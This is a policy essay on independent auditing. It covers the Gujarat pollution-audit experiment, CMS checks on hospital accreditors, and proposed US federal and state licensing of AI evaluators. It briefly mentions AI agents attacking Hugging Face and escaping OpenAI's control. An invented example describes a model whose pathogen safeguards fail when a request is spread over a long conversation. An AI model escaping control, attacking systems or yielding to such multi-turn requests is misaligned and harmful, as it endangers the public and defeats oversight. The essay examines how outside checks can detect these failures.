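Makers of medical devices choose and pay their certifiers, and public companies choose and pay their auditors. Nearly every industry does the same, so researchers can rarely see what would happen if somebody else did the hiring. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an exception in Gujarat, a state in western India, where the researchers worked with the pollution regulator to assign auditors to factories at random. They also had engineers measure the pollution a second time, which showed how often the auditors had reported false results.

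The American government has used second inspections to check the private bodies that inspect hospitals. It found that these bodies often miss serious problems, but in 2026 it decided to stop measuring them this way.

### Gujarat's audits before the experiment

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board regulates about 20,000 industrial plants. In 1996 the state's High Court introduced a yearly audit for plants likely to pollute heavily. Each of these plants hires a private firm, whose staff visit for about a day in each of three seasons. They take samples, including wastewater and boiler smoke, and report the results to the board.

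The rules were strict on paper. Every audit team needed four people with suitable degrees, and the board had to recertify the team every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the board could bar a firm that filed false reports.

Auditors and plants told the researchers that a plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300). Plants that disclosed a payment had paid 24,000 rupees on average. Taking and analysing all the samples would have cost about 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, so some auditors were evidently not taking them all. The board considered the reports too inaccurate to use and barely reviewed them. Industry then sued unsuccessfully to abolish the audits, arguing that the board never followed up on them.

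### A new way to hire and check auditors

The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new arrangement in 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. The new arrangement had five elements:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use it.
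- The auditor's pay came from a central pool of money that the researchers had raised, so the plant paid nothing.
- Every auditor received the same fee in the first year, 45,000 rupees (about $900) per plant. This was enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.
- Staff of independent engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds, but neither they nor the plants knew when the colleges would come.
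- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per plant, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

The researchers scored each auditor by subtracting the college's reading for each pollutant from the auditor's. They divided each difference by the pollutant's standard deviation, a measure of how widely readings vary, so they could average the results across pollutants. An auditor whose readings matched the college's exactly scored zero.

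Late in the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of plants under the old arrangement. The auditors there did not know this might happen, and the results did not affect their pay.

### Fewer false reports and somewhat less pollution

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for suspended particles, a harmful component of smoke. They reported that 73% of plants were between 75% and 100% of the limit. The colleges found 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limits.

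The auditors were making numbers up. Daily variation in pollution would have kept the two sets of readings from matching perfectly, but it would have made the auditors' readings too high about as often as too low, and it would not have clustered them just under the legal limit.

The new arrangement reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, but some auditors continued to misreport. At plants under the arrangement, auditors placed 39% of the particle readings in the band just below the limit, while the colleges found 14% of readings there.

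About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution at plants in both groups. Plants under the new arrangement polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average, mostly because their wastewater was cleaner. A few extremely dirty plants under the old arrangement account for part of this gap. Capping the highest 1% of readings shrinks it to 0.11.

The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the improvement came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from an honest audit. The board threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where the reading was less than one and a half times the limit. Accurate audits seem to have changed the plants' behaviour only where the regulator was willing to act on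 them.

### What the experiment could not separate

Plants in the new arrangement got random assignment of auditors, the central pool and re-measurement together, so the experiment cannot show how well any one of these would have worked without the others. The researchers had too few plants to test each element separately, and they doubted that some would work alone. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would benefit from a reputation for leniency even with re-measurement. Without re-measurement, an auditor could take a higher fee and invent the readings as before.

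The bonus for accuracy began a year after the rest of the new arrangement, so there is some evidence of its separate effect. Reported pollution at plants under the arrangement had been falling, probably because they were cleaning up, and then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year. There was no similar jump at the other plants. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more honest, though more audit firms also joined the arrangement that year, and they may have reported differently.

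The evidence on re-measurement alone is more tentative. After the colleges re-measured one of an auditor's plants under the old arrangement, the auditor reported more accurately at other plants under that arrangement. Auditors may have realised that someone could check them there too.

The experiment rules out the explanation that the new arrangement simply attracted more honest firms. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, and they reported more violations at the plants they were assigned to than at the plants that hired them.

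It is still unclear whether random assignment would discourage evaluators from competing to invent better tests, as Scholl argues. Gujarat's auditors all used the same standard methods, and under the old arrangement they competed by charging less and being lenient. AI evaluators need to invent tests, so California would have to consider Scholl's objection if it adopted a proposal for the state to assign them. Duflo and colleagues also suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to get to know a client, which would surely apply to an evaluator working inside an AI developer.

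The study lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that the colleges might eventually have begun to collude with the auditors. The new arrangement also did not make more plants take part. In each of the two years, about 30% of the plants assigned to it submitted no audit, despite the threat of closure.

### Extra government inspections

The pollution board also sends its own inspectors to plants. Alongside the audit experiment, the researchers tested whether more of these visits would help. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) found that the extra visits made plants only slightly more likely to comply.

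According to J-PAL, a research centre for randomised experiments, the programme guaranteed each plant one inspection in the first quarter of the year and gave it a 66% chance of another in each of the next three quarters, so a plant could expect about three in total. Plants in the programme were inspected more than twice as often as the others, but the board could not choose which plants received the extra inspections.

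That restriction probably explains the weak result. When the board chooses which plants to inspect, it concentrates on those it thinks are dirtiest. It may inspect these ten times a year, while half of all plants get fewer than one visit a year. The random visits found fewer extreme violators, and the board seldom punished other plants severely. In the working-paper version of the study, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2014) estimated that an inspection in the expanded programme cost a plant about half as much as an ordinary one.

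The researchers then used a statistical model to estimate that inspections chosen by the board reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. The board did this well even though it had poor information about how much each plant pollutes. Honest audits would supply that information.

The colleges also chose their visits at random, yet the audits improved. Each auditor reported on many plants and did not know which readings the colleges would check, so it had reason to be careful with all of them. An extra government inspection gave a plant reason to worry only if its pollution was bad enough to punish. The comparison is imperfect because the colleges' checks were introduced alongside new rules on how auditors were hired and paid. But it supports the accounting Board's practice of choosing most audits by risk and a few at random.

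### How private accreditors stand in for government

American hospitals must meet federal health and safety conditions to treat patients under Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers older people. A hospital can ask a state agency to inspect it, or it can pay a private accreditor such as the Joint Commission. If an approved accreditor passes the hospital, the government "deems" it to have met the conditions. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, approves accreditors for up to six years at a time after comparing their standards and methods with its own.

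CMS has also checked the accreditors' results, through what it calls look-back validation surveys. *Medicare Program; Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs)* (2026), a new CMS rule that will take effect in June 2027, describes these surveys. State inspectors went to a sample of hospitals within 60 days of the accreditor's visit and did their own complete inspection, without knowing what the accreditor had found. In the 2019 fiscal year, they visited 99 of the 3,332 accredited general hospitals, or 3%.

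CMS then calculated a disparity rate. It counted the inspections in which the state found at least one serious deficiency that the accreditor had missed, provided that the problem had probably existed when the accreditor was there. A deficiency was serious if it substantially limited the hospital's ability to give adequate care or endangered patients. The formula is:

Disparity rate = (inspections with at least one missed serious deficiency ÷ all look-back inspections) × 100

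Suppose that state inspectors visit 60 hospitals and find serious deficiencies in 30. The accreditor had reported all the serious deficiencies at 10 of those hospitals and missed at least one at the other 20. The disparity rate is 20 ÷ 60, or 33%, because it is a share of all the hospitals visited. Among the 30 hospitals with serious deficiencies, the accreditor missed at least one at 67%.

The rate is also the same whether an accreditor misses one serious deficiency at a hospital or ten. An accreditor gets no credit for finding something that the state inspectors overlook.

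The table shows the figures for 2019, the last year before the pandemic reduced the number of inspections. Critical access hospitals are small and mostly rural.

| Type of facility | Accredited facilities | Look-back inspections | Disparity rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| General hospitals | 3,332 | 99 | 42% |
| Psychiatric hospitals | 466 | 20 | 45% |
| Critical access hospitals | 449 | 13 | 46% |
| Outpatient surgery centres | 1,803 | 67 | 34% |
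| Hospices | 2,458 | 32 | 19% |
| Home health agencies | 4,034 | 84 | 8% |

The rate for general hospitals had fallen by five percentage points since 2018, but a change of that size could easily be due to chance in a sample of 99. For critical access hospitals, the result of a single inspection changes the rate by almost eight points. The samples show that accreditors often missed serious problems, but they are too small to show much about trends.

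CMS suspended the look-back inspections during the pandemic, so its 2026 rule still relies on the 2019 figures. NCHR, a health research group that criticised the accreditors in its comments on the rule, cites somewhat higher rates, 46% for hospitals and 57% for psychiatric hospitals. These may come from the smaller 2020 sample. The pandemic also delayed CMS's yearly reports to Congress, and CMS decided to cover 2022 to 2024 in a single report.

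### The objection about different days

Accreditors and others object that a hospital can change in 60 days. The state inspectors may find a problem that did not exist when the accreditor visited, and that problem then counts in the disparity rate as one the accreditor missed.

This is a fair criticism, but it applies only to hospitals that got worse. If a hospital corrects a fault soon after the accreditor's visit, the state inspectors will not find it, and the rate will stay the same or fall. Hospitals may well get worse, because staff who have just passed an inspection can relax. But many of the missed deficiencies were of a kind that probably lasts for months. Plunkett's *2020 Report to Congress* identifies problems with the physical environment and fire safety as prominent among them, along with infection control and patients' rights. A hospital found without a proper fire barrier in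 March probably lacked one when the accreditor visited in February.

CMS could measure the effect of the delay by sending two state teams to the same hospitals up to 60 days apart. If the second team found new serious problems at 10% of them, the delay could account for only about a quarter of the 42% rate. Such a test was less necessary in Gujarat, because changes in the weather or the production schedule could not explain why so many readings fell just below the limit.

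In its 2026 rule, CMS largely accepted the objection. It acknowledged that look-back inspections do not allow a one-to-one comparison and added that they burden hospitals with two full inspections in quick succession.

### From second inspections to observers

CMS had been testing a replacement for some years. AHA's *CMS posts compliance survey data, tests streamlined validation process* (2018) reported the start of a pilot, intended to reduce duplication, in which government inspectors accompanied the accreditor's team and watched it work.

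For these visits CMS uses a "process disparity rate", which is the number of Medicare conditions the observers found the team had missed, as a percentage of those it should have examined. A team that examined 75 of 100 would have a rate of 25%. In the first year of the pilot, the average for 11 hospital inspections was 10%.

That figure measures something different from the 42%, although it looks much better. A team can examine every condition and still reach the wrong conclusion. The FAA's certification of the 737 MAX showed that people can follow the established process and misunderstand what they are approving.

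A look-back inspection shows that an accreditor missed something but not why, which an observer may be able to explain. The observers found that some teams kept to a strict timetable even when they needed to investigate a problem further. Some used yes-or-no checklists where state inspectors would have looked more deeply, and some may have accepted what hospital staff told them without checking it.

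The original proposal, published in the Federal Register (2024), would have kept both methods. Most commenters on validation asked CMS to phase out or abandon the look-back inspections, and CMS then dropped them and kept only the observers. Under the final rule, an accreditor whose teams perform poorly under observation must send CMS an improvement plan within 10 business days, and CMS will publish the plan after approving it.

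CMS should have kept a few look-back inspections, because people tend to be more careful when someone is watching. CMS had worried that accreditors would send their best teams to observed inspections, and was reassured when it rarely saw the same surveyors twice. But an average surveyor can also make a special effort for a day. During the pilot, the accreditors knew in advance that observers were coming. Under the rule, observers should come unannounced, but CMS admits it may have to be flexible because the travel is hard to arrange.

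According to The Joint Commission's *Understanding CMS Validation Surveys and Disparity Rates*, the observers do not inspect the hospital separately or write their own report on it. State agencies still investigate complaints at accredited hospitals, but someone usually has to notice a problem before there is a complaint.

### Payment by the hospital

Hospitals pay their accreditors, and some accreditors also sell them advice on how to pass. CMS began looking into this after a 2017 article in *The Wall Street Journal* described three hospitals with serious safety problems. CMS had expelled two of them from Medicare, yet their accreditor left the accreditation status of all three unchanged. In 2024 CMS proposed barring accreditors from selling advice to a hospital in the 12 months before its next scheduled inspection.

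The disparity rate is not a measure of how much harm these payments do, because state inspectors differ from accreditors in their methods as well as in who pays them. Home health agencies also pay their accreditors, and their disparity rate was only 8%, so payment cannot fully explain the rate at hospitals. Hospitals are far more complicated, which gives inspectors more to miss. The Gujarat experiment is better evidence that hiring and payment matter, because it compared the same audit firms under two arrangements. However, the effect of payment cannot be separated from the effects of the other changes in the experiment.

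### Repeating an AI evaluation

Re-inspection worked best in Gujarat, where the colleges could measure the same pollutants at the same points with the same equipment. It was also cheap. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the whole reform, including some of the plants' spending on pollution control, at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits at about $7,300. Hospital inspections take more people and more judgement, so the second visit cost more and its results were easier to dispute.

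Some AI evaluations resemble the pollution readings. A second team can rerun the test if the evaluator has recorded its prompts and settings and the developer has kept the same version of the model. The accreditors' objection about different days would not apply, because the model will not have changed. The answers may vary a little between runs, but the team can repeat the test enough times to allow for that. The team would still need the developer to provide the model.

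Repeating a test would expose an evaluator that had invented or misreported its results, but not one that had chosen the wrong test. The colleges in Gujarat measured only the pollutants on the official list, so they would have missed a poison that was not on it. Estimating how many flaws both inspectors have missed requires other methods.

Other evaluations have no agreed answer to check results against. METR and OpenAI reached different conclusions about why the agents attacked Hugging Face, although both had access to the agents' written reasoning. A second team might have reached a third conclusion without anyone being careless or dishonest. A supervisor could ask each team for its evidence, but it could not score METR by how far its conclusion was from the correct answer, as the researchers in Gujarat scored their auditors.

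## The FRONTIER Act's federal licence for AI verifiers

No federal agency in the United States supervises private AI evaluators. The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), a 2026 U.S. House bill, would give that job to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The Under Secretary would license evaluators as independent verification organizations (IVOs), read their reports and revoke the licences of those whose work proved inadequate.

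Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, and the House sent it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). By early December, neither chamber had passed it, and one of its main sponsors was rewriting it.

### From a discussion draft to H.R. 9925

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had published a much longer discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, on 4 June. It ran to 269 pages and also dealt with jobs, cybersecurity and research (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). It would have regulated developers with annual revenue of $500 million or more, and barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models. Two technology trade groups supported it. Consumer organisations and the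 AFL-CIO, a federation of trade unions, questioned the limits on state law. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

H.R. 9925 keeps only the draft's part on frontier models. Under the draft, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would have licensed the IVOs, according to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. The bill gives that role to a new Under Secretary. The Secretary of Commerce appoints the Under Secretary, and the bill does not protect the Under Secretary from dismissal.

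The draft also contained protections for employees who report problems, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. H.R. 9925 has no such protections. An employee, like any member of the public, could report a serious incident to the Under Secretary in confidence, but the bill would not stop the company from firing them for it.

In November, Democrats won majorities in both chambers of the Congress that begins on 3 January 2027. Obernolte hopes to pass the bill before then, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). If it doesn't pass by then, someone will have to reintroduce it.

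Trahan has published a summary, but not the full text, of a revised bill that would leave stricter state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte. The new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models. Neither account mentions a change in how an IVO gains or loses its licence.

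In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the Democratic majorities to press for safety legislation, but considers the legislation's scope and timing uncertain while a Republican is president. The July text is the most detailed federal plan for supervising evaluators so far, even if Congress never votes on it in that form.

### Which developers need which check

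The bill applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It sorts their developers by total revenue and total spending on AI development over the previous 36 months.

| Developer | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | None required |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Yearly audit; the auditor needs no licence |
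| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Yearly audit, plus continuing assessment by a licensed IVO |

A developer must exceed both amounts to enter a higher group. A company that spent $20 billion on training but had sold almost nothing would therefore need neither an audit nor an IVO. It would still have to publish a report on each model it released and tell the Under Secretary about serious incidents.

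The Under Secretary may raise the thresholds but not lower them. This could become a problem if better training methods let developers build equally dangerous models with less computing power or money.

### The yearly audit without a licence

The bill requires every large developer to publish a framework of its own rules for finding and reducing catastrophic risks. It defines these as material risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident might involve a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, carries out a cyberattack by itself or escapes its developer's control.

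The developer must also hire a third-party auditor each year to check whether the developer has followed the framework. The auditor needs experience with frontier safety, and neither company may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result. This audit would fill the gap that Zvi found in OpenAI's embedded assessments.

This kind of audit cannot show that the framework is good enough. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks, but a developer could meet them, follow its framework and still release a dangerous model.

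Nobody would supervise the auditors either. The Under Secretary would receive their reports but would have no explicit right to see their working papers and no power to bar a careless firm. The auditors might have few papers to inspect anyway, because the developer may forbid them to take notes or copy documents. The accounting Board's inspectors, by contrast, do most of their work by reading such papers.

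### How an evaluator gets a licence

Very large developers also need an IVO, and the Under Secretary has much more to do in their case. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the Under Secretary must write conflict-of-interest rules. IVOs would have to disclose their funding sources and check the independence of their staff and leaders.

Each applicant then submits a plan, which must set out the tests and methods the applicant would use, how it would get a developer to correct a fault, and how it would keep its methods up to date. The plan must also name any subcontractors and give the qualifications of the people who would do the work.

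The Under Secretary may grant a licence only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate to make the models it assesses acceptably safe. Panels of experts on particular risks can advise on the decision.

Some existing evaluators might not qualify. Accenture, which runs a joint business group with Anthropic, would probably struggle to show independence. METR would have to explain the free computing power it has accepted from OpenAI.

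Financial auditors all follow standards that the accounting Board writes, whereas each IVO would propose its own methods. Fathom (2026) considers this an advantage because the law would not require one way of testing and licensed firms could compete to improve theirs. This is a good argument because AI tests go out of date within months. But the Under Secretary would need staff who can judge an unfamiliar method before anyone has used it under the law, and would find it harder to compare results across IVOs.

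Once the Under Secretary licenses the first IVO with room for a client, developers have up to a year to hire one. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, the rules would be due in September 2027. If licensing the first IVO took another six months, developers could wait until March 2029 to hire one, and its first report might not arrive until September 2029.

### What the Under Secretary receives

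An IVO checks whether the developer's framework, management, monitoring and safeguards are adequate, which is a broader question than whether the developer has followed its own rules. Its review also covers models that the developer only uses internally. It would probably have covered the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, which the EU's AI Act might not have covered.

The bill's standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which means that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. An IVO therefore has to estimate benefits as well as risks, whereas the evaluators now working inside developers mostly look for dangers. Two IVOs could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a model is acceptable if they estimated its benefits differently.

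The developer must give the IVO access to the records, staff and systems it reasonably needs, or face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. METR had no such right of access at OpenAI. If a developer restricts the IVO's access in any important way, the IVO must describe the restriction in its report.

The IVO decides how often to report, but must do so at least every six months. It must send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The report describes the methods, any weaknesses and the corrections the IVO recommends. A senior member of the IVO certifies that the report omits nothing important.

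Sending the report to the developer and the government at the same time would stop the developer from delaying a finished report or editing it before the government sees it. An IVO could still show the developer earlier drafts, as METR did. IVOs must keep the materials supporting each report for five years, and the Under Secretary can demand them. The bill leaves unclear whether these materials include drafts and the developer's comments, so it would be sensible to specify in the rules that they do.

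The developer has 14 days to tell the IVO what it will do about the recommendations, and the IVO then has seven days to judge whether this is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must send the Under Secretary its response, including the IVO's opinion, and publish a redacted copy of the report. The Under Secretary can review redactions that seem excessive.

### How an IVO loses its licence

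The Under Secretary must revoke a licence after finding any of the following:

- The IVO's plan is seriously misleading or inaccurate.
- The IVO has departed from its plan in a way that seriously impairs its work.
- A change has compromised its independence from the AI industry.
- A model it verified is not acceptably safe, or was not in the past.
- New technology has made its methods obsolete.
- It has failed to meet its other obligations, such as reporting on time.

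The rule about unsafe models has one exception. The IVO keeps its licence if it can prove that it reported the flaw and recommended an adequate correction, and that the model remained unsafe because the developer did not make the correction. The text contains no defence for an IVO that carefully followed an approved plan but missed a flaw that nobody else would have found.

The bill makes the IVO responsible for the result. This is stricter than the supervision of financial auditors, who may escape blame for false accounts if they had good evidence for their opinion. An IVO that knew its plan had a gap would have a strong reason to look beyond the plan, which is useful when nobody can write a complete list of tests in advance.

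The rule could also make reports less useful. An IVO could protect itself by listing every conceivable weakness and recommending a correction for each, so that it could later point to the relevant warning. The Under Secretary would then have trouble telling which warnings mattered.

Revocation might also be too drastic to use. The Under Secretary could write milder measures into the rules, but the bill requires revocation once the Under Secretary officially finds a model unsafe. If there were only two or three IVOs, an Under Secretary might hesitate to make that finding, for the reason Scholl gives about large accounting firms.

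An IVO faces little other legal risk. The bill sets fines for developers but none for IVOs. It also protects an IVO from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless the victim proves by "clear and convincing evidence" that the IVO's wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Victims who lost only property could not sue the IVO. Unlike Freedman's earlier proposal, the bill gives developers no such protection.

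### An invented IVO that misses a flaw

Suppose an IVO called Larkfield assesses a developer called Orrin. Orrin's model refuses to help make a pathogen if someone asks directly, but complies if the person spreads the request over a long conversation. Larkfield tests the model with 3,000 single questions and concludes that the safeguards are adequate.

| Date | What happens | What reaches the Under Secretary |
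|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Larkfield submits its report | A favourable report that describes the tests as single questions |
| 31 March | Orrin's response is due | Orrin's framework, a summary of the findings and Larkfield's favourable opinion |
| 20 June | Larkfield reads Orrin's records of misuse and realises that its finding was wrong | Nothing yet |
| 27 June | Larkfield's supplemental report is due | A description of the flaw and a recommended correction |
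| 18 July | Orrin's response is due, assuming it received the report on 27 June | Orrin's plan to fix the flaw and Larkfield's opinion of the plan |

For almost four months, the Under Secretary's office has only one clue: Larkfield asked no follow-up questions. An official who knew how people get around safeguards might notice this in March, ask for the prompts and order more tests, but one who only checked that the report was complete would probably find nothing wrong.

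If Orrin's staff discovered the problem in April, the bill does not clearly require them to report it. The 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents covers theft of a model, actual catastrophic harm, loss of control and certain kinds of deception by a model, but not the discovery of a weak safeguard.

If Larkfield believed the flaw created an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. Otherwise, it would have seven days to send the supplemental report. If it never looked at the misuse records, the Under Secretary might receive another favourable report in September.

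In June, Larkfield would have to decide whether to file a supplemental report disclosing that a model it had verified was unsafe in March, and that nobody knew because of a mistake in its own tests. If it did, the bill, read literally, would require the Under Secretary to revoke its licence, even though Larkfield had found and reported the mistake itself. If it kept quiet, it would break the law but might never be caught. Congress could remove this incentive to stay silent by allowing a milder penalty for an IVO that promptly reports its own error.

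### Whether the supervisor may test a model

H.R. 9925 would let the Under Secretary's staff read an IVO's report and supporting materials. The Under Secretary could also require a very large developer to obtain an extra assessment, or a licensed IVO to produce one, to "reproduce or validate assessment findings". The bill would not give government staff a right to test a model themselves, though they could still do so if the developer agreed.

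An official who doubted Larkfield's methods could order a second assessment, in which another IVO would hold long conversations with the same model. Orrin would have to give that IVO access to the model.

However, the second IVO would be a less independent check than the engineering colleges in Gujarat, because it might hope to win Orrin's business or expect Larkfield to review its work the following year. The large accounting firms' reviews of one another before 2002 had the same weakness. The bill does not specify who pays for the extra assessment or whether the original IVO may do it, so the rules would have to settle both.

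Relying on IVOs for every test could also erode the government's own expertise, as delegation to Boeing seems to have done at the FAA. The Under Secretary's staff would have to judge methods they had no legal right to try themselves.

### Powers over the developer

An IVO can report a developer's legal violations to the Attorney General and to any state attorneys general who have chosen to receive such reports. The attorneys general can sue for penalties or a court order if the developer breaches duties such as giving access or answering the IVO's reports, but the bill does not expressly require a developer to carry out an IVO's recommendations. A developer could respond on time that it disagreed, and the Under Secretary would receive the response along with the IVO's opinion that it was inadequate.

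The Secretary of Commerce can issue an emergency order to restrict or suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it after finding that the danger remains. The developer can request a hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order, and can later challenge a final order in court. Breaking an order can cost up to $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully is a crime.

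The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but does not need their agreement. No other federal official, including the President, could restrict a model for posing an imminent catastrophic risk (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026).

The government has few options between a written recommendation and an emergency order. Fathom welcomed the bill but asked for more tools to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. The Gujarat experiment supports this request, because honest audits there reduced pollution mainly at the plants the regulator was willing to punish.

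### Staff, money and the number of IVOs

H.R. 9925 does not appropriate money for the Under Secretary's office or require it to hire a certain number or kind of staff. Large developers would pay a fee, but only to cover the cost of keeping a register of them. Congress would have to decide separately to fund the office's licensing of IVOs and review of their work. The accounting Board's compulsory fee is a much more secure source of funding.

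Vedomosti reports that the bill would provide $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029. Neither this funding nor CAISI appears in H.R. 9925, so the figure probably comes from the June draft.

The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report each year on how many IVOs had licences, whether they could meet demand, what kept new ones from entering the market and how independent they were. These reports could warn Congress of a shortage like the one among Europe's medical device certifiers. But the bill does not require the office to review how well the Under Secretary supervises the IVOs.

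### Who chooses the IVO

The sponsors defend the bill mainly as a way to check the most powerful models without burdening smaller companies. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Obernolte argues that the bill would protect people from catastrophic risk and give developers clear rules. Trahan stresses the advantages of a single national standard. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cites the escape of OpenAI's agents, announced two days earlier, as the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, calls the bill "not perfect" but wants one that can pass.

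None of them discusses who should choose the IVO. Under the bill, the developer may hire any licensed IVO that will take the work. The developer would presumably also pay the IVO, although the text does not specify who pays. The bill bans tying payment to results for the yearly audit, but such a ban would cover IVOs only if the Under Secretary put one in the rules. The bill also sets no minimum term for an IVO, so a developer could replace one after a critical report.

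Fathom made a similar objection in June to an OpenAI plan. By Fathom's account, the plan would have let developers hire their own auditors, who would not have needed a government licence. CAISI would have set the audit methods but not the level of safety a model must reach, and the government's role would have been advisory. Anthropic proposed licensed evaluators, with pooled funding and safeguards to stop developers from shopping for a lenient one. Its proposal would have let the government block or deter the release of a model that evaluators found unacceptably risky.

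H.R. 9925 takes licensing and a safety standard from the stricter approach but lets the developer choose its evaluator. Its access rules clearly improve on voluntary arrangements because an IVO would no longer need the developer's goodwill to see a model, although it would still need that goodwill to keep its contract. The threat of losing its licence might make an IVO resist pressure from the developer, but only if it expected the Under Secretary to discover what it had left out.

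Congress could let the Under Secretary assign an IVO to each developer and pay it from a compulsory fee. Larkfield would then have no reason to fear losing Orrin's business over a critical report. Scholl's concern about weaker competition would remain, but IVOs could compete for assignments if the Under Secretary gave more work to those that found flaws others had missed.

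## State laws in California, Illinois and Connecticut

Three American states have passed laws that rely on private AI evaluators. California has created a compulsory register of evaluators and a voluntary designation for those with more expertise. Illinois requires annual audits from 2028, and Connecticut has a pilot with up to five approved independent verification organizations (IVOs).

California's two laws specify in some detail who may serve as an evaluator and what evaluators must disclose, but contain much less on how the state would detect poor work. A state report in November 2026 recommended stronger powers, which would require new legislation.

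### California's register

Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813 on 9 September 2026. Neither law requires a developer to hire an evaluator, though Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said "We cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework," according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

AB 1405 applies to audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. One such law, SB 53 of 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. AB 1405 would probably cover an evaluator's check of whether OpenAI had followed its framework.

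From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or carry out a covered audit in California without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. An applicant gives its name and contact details, the laws it audits against, its certifications, a description of its services and a standard operating procedure that refers to recognised standards, but none of this tests how well it evaluates AI.

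The independence rules bar an evaluator from doing an audit if a financial, business or other interest could reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. An evaluator also may not evaluate its own earlier work, or assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for the subject of that audit at the company within the previous 12 months. For example, a researcher who ran a developer's biology tests in June and joined an evaluator in September could not audit those tests in December, but her new colleagues could.

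The ban on evaluating one's own work could cause problems for embedded evaluators. An audit report must include measures to fix any deficiencies, so an evaluator that returns the following year may have to judge a fix it proposed. The agency will need to decide when this breaks the ban.

Each report must also give the audit's scope, results, limits and supporting documentation, and state whether the company followed its internal safety standards. The evaluator signs and dates a statement on compliance. It must keep its reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, twice as long as the FRONTIER Act would require of IVOs, so a supervisor could investigate an evaluation long after the developer had retired the model.

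The agency can investigate alleged violations. If it confirms one, it can remove the evaluator from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General or another authority. From 2029, removal will have much the same effect as revoking a licence, because it will be unlawful for the evaluator to do covered audits.

Licensed accountants automatically satisfy some of the independence and reporting requirements, and the California Board of Accountancy coordinates enforcement against them. Accountants know a lot about evidence and record-keeping, but their licence does not show that they can judge whether a model would help someone make a pathogen.

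AB 1405 may also miss much of what evaluators do, because its definition suits auditors who check procedures better than researchers who study models. For example, it would cover METR's tests of how well a model can hack only if they counted as an audit of something the developer needs in order to comply with state law.

A 2025 version of the bill, as described by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, would have barred evaluators from retaliating against employees who reported them to the state. Such reports would give a supervisor useful information at little expense. For example, employees of an audit firm would know if it had made up records of planning meetings, which an inspector reading the file might miss.

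### Designation as an IVO

SB 813 lets registered evaluators apply for a higher status, that of an IVO. The agency can designate an evaluator as an IVO if it has shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and in choosing assessment methods. The full text is in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

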